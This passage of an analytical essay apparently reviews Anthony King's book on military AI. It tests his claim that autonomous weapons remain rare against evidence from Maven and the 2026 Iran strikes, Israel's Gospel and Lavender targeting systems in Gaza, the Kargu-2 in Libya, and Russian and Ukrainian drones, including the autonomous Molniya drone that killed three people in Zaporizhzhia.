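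His claim about organisation doesn't depend on that strike, and others support it. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) presents the same corps's work with Maven as a success story about soldiers and commercial software firms. A scholar and former naval intelligence officer argues in an article published by Georgia Tech (2026) that digital systems are "only as good as the organizations that use them". Franz-Stefan Gady, reviewing King's book for *Survival*, called it essential reading for defence professionals and, in a passage the publisher quotes, praised it for judging military AI by whether institutions can use it well.

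But autonomous swarms would also need programmers, as King himself says, so the need for programmers does not distinguish augmentation from automation. King has shown that AI needs people to run it, which is a good answer to the idea of an army without people. His evidence doesn't show how much those people control at the moment of an attack.

Armed forces depend on technology companies in any case. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year for work by nine AI firms, or firms with large stakes in them. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy who reviewed King for *Foreign Affairs*, drew attention to the global commercial interests of companies such as Microsoft and Palantir, which may not match those of the armies they serve. King also discusses Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, which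 gave a private businessman influence over operations in Ukraine.

### Gaza and the twenty-second check

The strongest evidence against King's reassuring account of human control comes from his own chapter on targeting. Israel used a system called the Gospel to propose targets in Gaza, mainly buildings, and another called Lavender to identify people as suspected militants. Alnajar's review of the book in the *Journal of Peace Research* cites King's figures for both systems. The Gospel raised Israel's output from about 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Lavender raised it to 428 a day, and officers had about 20 seconds to confirm that a target was male before authorising a strike.

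At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 428 in under two and a half hours. If the software were wrong about one person in ten, it would wrongly list more than 40 people every day, and checking their sex would not catch a man mistaken for a fighter. A person would still have approved every strike. The Israeli military disputes this account and has said that its systems are only tools for analysts, who must check each target independently.

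People also tend to trust a computer's suggestions too much, especially when rushed, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Alnajar complains that King mentions it once, early in the book, and never applies it to Gaza. He also says that King reports the civilian casualties but says little about the law of war or who should answer for mistakes.

King answers that when commanders defer to AI, "that is a collective human choice". He has a point, since blaming the algorithm would excuse the people who decided that 20 seconds was enough and accepted the risk to civilians. They could have hired more analysts or approved fewer strikes.

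Alnajar accepts the sociological point but replies that choosing to defer is different from meaningful oversight. King's answer is also too broad, because a government that released a fully autonomous swarm would be making a collective human choice too. If that is enough to count as human control, no weapon could be a counterexample to King's thesis, and his distinction between helping people and replacing them loses most of its meaning. He needs a standard for how much an approving officer must know and be able to change, but the book doesn't give one.

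Kalpouzos's review is harsher about the practice than about the book. Its introduction describes companies' software reshaping war while armies keep "just enough procedural 'human control' to deflect responsibility". The Gaza figures make this accusation plausible, but they do not show what the officers intended.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, after King's book came out. In the first 24 hours, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as they could have struck before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

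This is roughly the war one would expect from King's book. The most important AI in the American campaign was in software that helped people choose targets. Jones and Kinsella (2026), in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*, also see the campaign as a continuation of a long effort to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it. The tenfold figure probably overstates the software's contribution somewhat, since American planners had studied Iran for decades and presumably had long lists of targets ready.

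Several hundred people could have checked each of 1,000 targets properly, so the numbers alone do not show that officers were careless. The quality of the checks depends on the time and information available for each target, and the public record on both is poor. RUSI's analysts say it remains unclear how much oversight people had over the AI tools, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also reports uncertainty about how the military was using Maven.

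A strike on the first day shows the harm that poor checking of targets can do. An American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps still did not show it as a school. Klare reports that a preliminary military assessment found the site had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely cause and that new technology probably was not to blame.

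Those two explanations are compatible. Somebody failed to update a file, which could have happened in any war. But when a system produces targets faster, people have less time to notice outdated files, unless the army also adds people to check them. RUSI's analysts blame poor checking of intelligence and say that cuts to the offices meant to prevent civilian harm probably made matters worse. King had warned in 2024 that AI-enabled targeting "can only be as good as its data", and cited Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 as an example of how badly a data-rich army could fail. Minab supports that warning, but it also suggests that he should have worried more about whether the people checking the data had enough time.

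The campaign also coincided with a dispute over who sets the limits on military AI. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and on 4 March the Trump administration declared the company a "supply chain risk". The government then barred it from military work and recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to replace it.

King's account of the military-tech complex gives reason to expect this kind of struggle between a state and its suppliers. The struggle fits less well with his view that autonomous weapons are a distraction, because the Pentagon was willing to lose a supplier whose model it was using in a war. However, the Pentagon may have cared mainly about the principle that a company should not dictate terms to an army.

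## What autonomous weapons have done in combat

In June 2025, King predicted that true autonomy would remain rare in combat, a claim that can be checked against later events. He made the prediction in an article for The Conversation, republished by Caithness Business, that criticised Britain's new Strategic Defence Review. Three outside experts under Lord Robertson, a former head of NATO, wrote the review. It recommended heavy spending on remote-controlled and autonomous systems, and a "digital targeting web" that would let a ship or aircraft find targets for the army's guns.

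King agreed that cheap drones had made conventional manoeuvre at the Ukrainian front almost impossible, and that British forces needed AI to sort their data. But he complained that new technology had "mesmerised" the reviewers, who had ignored how many soldiers a long war takes. By his figures, Ukraine had about 300,000 front-line combat troops and Russia about 400,000, and together they had suffered nearly 1.3 million casualties. The review kept Britain's regular forces at 136,000, down from 311,000 in the cold war. Of these, 73,000 were in the army, about a quarter of the number Ukraine had at the front.

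King is a little unfair to the review. The passage he quotes calls simple counts of people and equipment "outdated and inadequate" and attributes military effect to networks of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems, but it does not say that drones will replace soldiers.

The article does not define "true autonomy" or "rare". A fair test is whether autonomous weapons carry out more than a small share of attacks.

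### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known early case is from Libya. In March 2020, the UN-backed government's forces, with Turkish support, routed those of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. The government forces had the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and can use machine learning to recognise people. A year later, a UN panel of experts wrote that Haftar's retreating men had been "hunted down and remotely engaged".

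The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the passage, which is vaguer than the headlines it produced. The panel attributed the attacks to uncrewed combat aircraft "or" to autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, so remote-controlled aircraft may have done all the killing. The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link, but did not say what they hit. A footnote cited a single confidential source, according to Aviation Week's *UN*.

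Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that the manufacturer, STM, denied the drone had attacked autonomously. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official İsmail Demir insisted that Turkish forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. Both STM and Demir had a reputation to protect. STM's website also described an autonomous mode.

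Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the same university as King, thought the search for the first victim of an autonomous weapon was misguided. In *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021), he asked whether commanders had kept the drone away from civilians and whether its software could recognise someone who was wounded or surrendering. The second question was serious in Libya, where the targets were already fleeing. But the evidence that a Kargu-2 chose and killed anyone is too weak to count against King's skepticism.

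### Guidance for the last stretch

Far more evidence comes from Ukraine, most of it about terminal guidance, the software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a CSIS report by the analyst Kateryna Bondar, describes a widely used Ukrainian system, the VGI-9. A pilot flies the drone to the area by video link. If jamming interrupts the link on the way, a cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot then finds a target, confirms it and locks on. The software can then fly the drone into the target without help, even if the target is a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour.

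Portable Russian jammers protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, where an ordinary drone most needs its pilot. Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. The two claims are consistent with each other, but they come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and with companies that make the equipment, and a strike counts as accurate if it lands within a "reasonable radius". Very skilled pilots managed 30–50 per cent without autonomous navigation, so a good unit would gain much less than the headline figures suggest.

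None of this contradicts King's argument, since the pilot still chooses what to hit. The system is close to a standard example of augmentation, and a new operator can learn it in a day or less. It was uncommon at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones, so about one in 200 had them.

Terminal guidance has since become common. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the Molniya, a small Russian fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, whose first version cost about $300. Every mass-produced Molniya model now has basic homing software. An operator picks the target, and the software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background, but it cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model in September 2025.

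Turning such a drone into an autonomous weapon would take few changes, which supports Scharre in his disagreement with King. The drone already has a camera and a processor, so its makers would have to add software that recognises kinds of target and stop requiring the pilot's confirmation. One Ukrainian company, ZIR, sells a module the size of a bar of soap that recognises infantry, civilian cars, lorries and tanks from a kilometre away. CSIS reports that the company is working towards a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself.

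### Drones without a radio link

In the 2025 study, Bondar judged that full autonomy was "not yet present" on the Ukrainian battlefield, but by April 2026 had concluded that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system".

The main evidence was a drone called the V2U. Those that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-phone modems, so an operator could have had some contact with them. Those it recovered that October and November had no modem or any other link, but they did have a small Nvidia computer with image-recognition software. Without a link to a pilot, such a drone must either fly to a fixed point or choose its own target. The second seems more likely, because it would be odd to put an expensive computer in a drone that only flies to a fixed point.

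The V2U is also the best candidate for a true swarm. In May 2025, seven of them reportedly detected a gathering of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled, and attacked together. Bondar suggests that they recognise one another by markings on their wings, but says this is an inference. An operator may have been involved, because the incident came before the first known V2Us without modems. Drones with identical software might also behave alike without coordinating.

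A Ukrainian claim is even harder to check. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of a test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. In his account, ten drones went into "Terminator mode", cut their own links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some. Kyiv has not confirmed this and has diplomatic reasons not to, while a drone developer has commercial reasons to tell the story. If it is true, autonomous weapons had killed soldiers about a year before King called them rare. Even then, the drones would count as a swarm only if they coordinated, which the account does not establish.

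The other evidence of swarms comes from marketing material. The Russian company Kronshtadt has advertised since 2021 a large drone that would direct up to ten small ones. Bondar found no evidence that anyone had fielded it, and Ukrainian soldiers had not seen it. So far the record on swarms is close to what King expected, but single drones that pick their own targets are harder to reconcile with his skepticism.

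### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is the attack of 6 July 2026 on Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Kramer investigated it for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026). A Molniya drone was heading for a petrol station when it failed to get round a building, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the men as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

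People made most of the decisions. They chose that petrol station and sent the drone there. They loaded it with pictures of the terrain so it could navigate by landmarks, and trained its software to recognise certain kinds of object. They also built it without an antenna, so nobody could call it off. The software kept the drone on course and, once near the station, selected what to hit, most likely the propane tanks.

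The three people died because the drone steered badly and hit a wall that nobody had chosen as a target. There is no sign that the software had selected the people either. A piloted drone can also crash, and a shell can fall short, but a pilot watching the video might have seen the building or the people near it in time.

The evidence that the drone had no pilot is fairly strong. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), it flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones that Ukraine examined had cameras but no antennas. Officials said the Nvidia computer from the attack was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain pictures and code showing which objects the drone would attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules shown to reporters were its Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars.

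The evidence has gaps. The photographs are of two other drones that failed to explode, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the article. Ukrainians did the forensic work. A Jetson alone proves little, since Ukrainian intelligence has also found one in a Russian cruise missile. The code shows what the drone could attack, but only a record of its last seconds would show what it selected, so the propane tanks remain the "most likely" target.

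Investigators will often have less evidence. Ukrainian companies encrypt their targeting software, and Small Wars Journal notes that a drone without a link may leave no operator's log or video feed. Video can also mislead. The maker of Russia's Lancet drone said it hit a fast Ukrainian boat, supposedly with help from AI, but specialists who watched the footage told Bondar that the flight path looked like a human pilot's.

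This may have been the first documented killing of its kind, but it probably wasn't the first. Bondar told Kramer that it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, made the broader claim that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. However, the OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) records a Ukrainian news report from ten months earlier of V2Us attacking crowds at a market.

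Whether the drone counts as autonomous depends on the definition. Under the Red Cross's, it was autonomous because it selected its target by matching it to a profile. Under the Pentagon's, it was autonomous if it would have attacked any propane tank it came across. If it could attack only at the station its operators had picked, a lawyer might call the tanks there a "specific target group" and the drone semi-autonomous. The published accounts don't establish which was the case. The drone was clearly not under meaningful human control, since nobody could look at the street or stop the attack.

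Responsibility is easier to assign here than campaigners' arguments imply. Somebody decided to send a bomb to a petrol station in a city, and that person is answerable whatever the software did afterwards. King could also point out how much human work went into the attack. But the drone needed no help after launch, so it is hard to describe as a tool that helped a pilot do a task.

### How common such attacks are

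Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, sending them in waves against petrol stations and military recruitment offices. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing its own in Crimea, where nobody has reported any deaths.

These tests are very weak evidence of how much of the fighting such weapons do. David Petraeus attributes nearly 90 per cent of Russian front-line casualties to uncrewed systems. No published count separates the human-piloted ones from the rest, but the available evidence suggests that people pilot the great majority. Kramer writes that earlier drones generally either have a pilot, connected by radio or fibre-optic cable, or fly to preset coordinates. Meduza reports that until now armies have used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator has chosen the target.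 Even the Ukrainian attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, which used dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, relied on people steering the machines remotely.

Autonomous attacks are hard to recognise, so the confirmed cases are presumably an undercount. But the undercount would have to be enormous to refute King. Ukraine alone built more than 5,000 drones a day in 2024, so there would have to be hundreds of unrecognised autonomous attacks a day before such attacks were no longer rare.

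The slow-moving front is also much as King would expect, since both armies still need hundreds of thousands of soldiers to hold it. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, offers a partial counterexample to his claim that drones do not favour the attacker. It reports that Russian forces made notable advances in several sectors in the summer of 2025, after drones had disrupted Ukrainian supply routes. These advances are much less relevant to his skepticism about autonomy.

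King's manpower figures can also support the opposite forecast. Ukrainian commanders told Bondar that they want to take people out of direct combat because Russia has far more soldiers. Drone pilots have become prime targets, and jamming keeps cutting their links to the drones. An army that is short of soldiers and keeps losing pilots has good reason to want drones that don't need them. However, Russia's planners expect the country to need a million drone specialists by 2030, across civilian and military work, which suggests that it is not preparing to do without operators.

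Autonomous weapons could also spread quickly. In Small Wars Journal, Gerald Mako argues that armies write their rules for hardware that stays the same for years, whereas a software update can give a drone new abilities within a week. If thousands of drones already carry the right camera and processor, autonomous weapons might go from rare to common without anyone building a new weapon. This seems to be the most serious challenge to King's prediction.

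### How others read the same events

Two Ukrainians described the Zaporizhzhia weapon to Kramer very differently. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that people would be living in a "Terminator" film within a few years. The drone expert Vadym Kushnikov called the weapon "a preprogrammed tool" that its makers had trained in virtual reality to follow certain objects.

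The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose 2007 article "Killer Robots" made the argument from responsibility well known, says that killer robots are already here. Their existence is hard to dispute after Zaporizhzhia, and King can accept it while still holding that they are rare. Their rarity does not reassure António Guterres and the Red Cross, who appealed for binding rules in the same month that Kramer's investigation appeared, because a weapon is easier to ban before armies depend on it.

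Kramer also reports the opposing view that armies should one day be required to put AI in their weapons, because a shell cannot check what it is about to hit. The Zaporizhzhia drone could check, but according to published accounts, its makers had trained it to look for propane tanks. Nothing in those accounts suggests that it would have turned away if it had detected people.

The Pentagon has responded by requesting about $54 billion for the 2027 fiscal year for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million (Inside Government Contracts, 2026). In April Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, promised a command for autonomous warfare. The Pentagon is now setting up this Autonomous Warfare Command, which is separate from the regional body of the same name that U.S. Southern Command announced in April (*Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

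American officials use "autonomous" loosely. A July memo that Breaking Defense (2026) obtained put most of the services' uncrewed vehicles, boats and small aircraft under one manager for "autonomy", whether or not anyone steers them. Much of the $54 billion could therefore go on remotely piloted drones. Even so, a request more than 200 times the previous sum is hard to reconcile with King's view that autonomy will stay marginal, unless the Pentagon is making the mistake he accuses the British reviewers of making.
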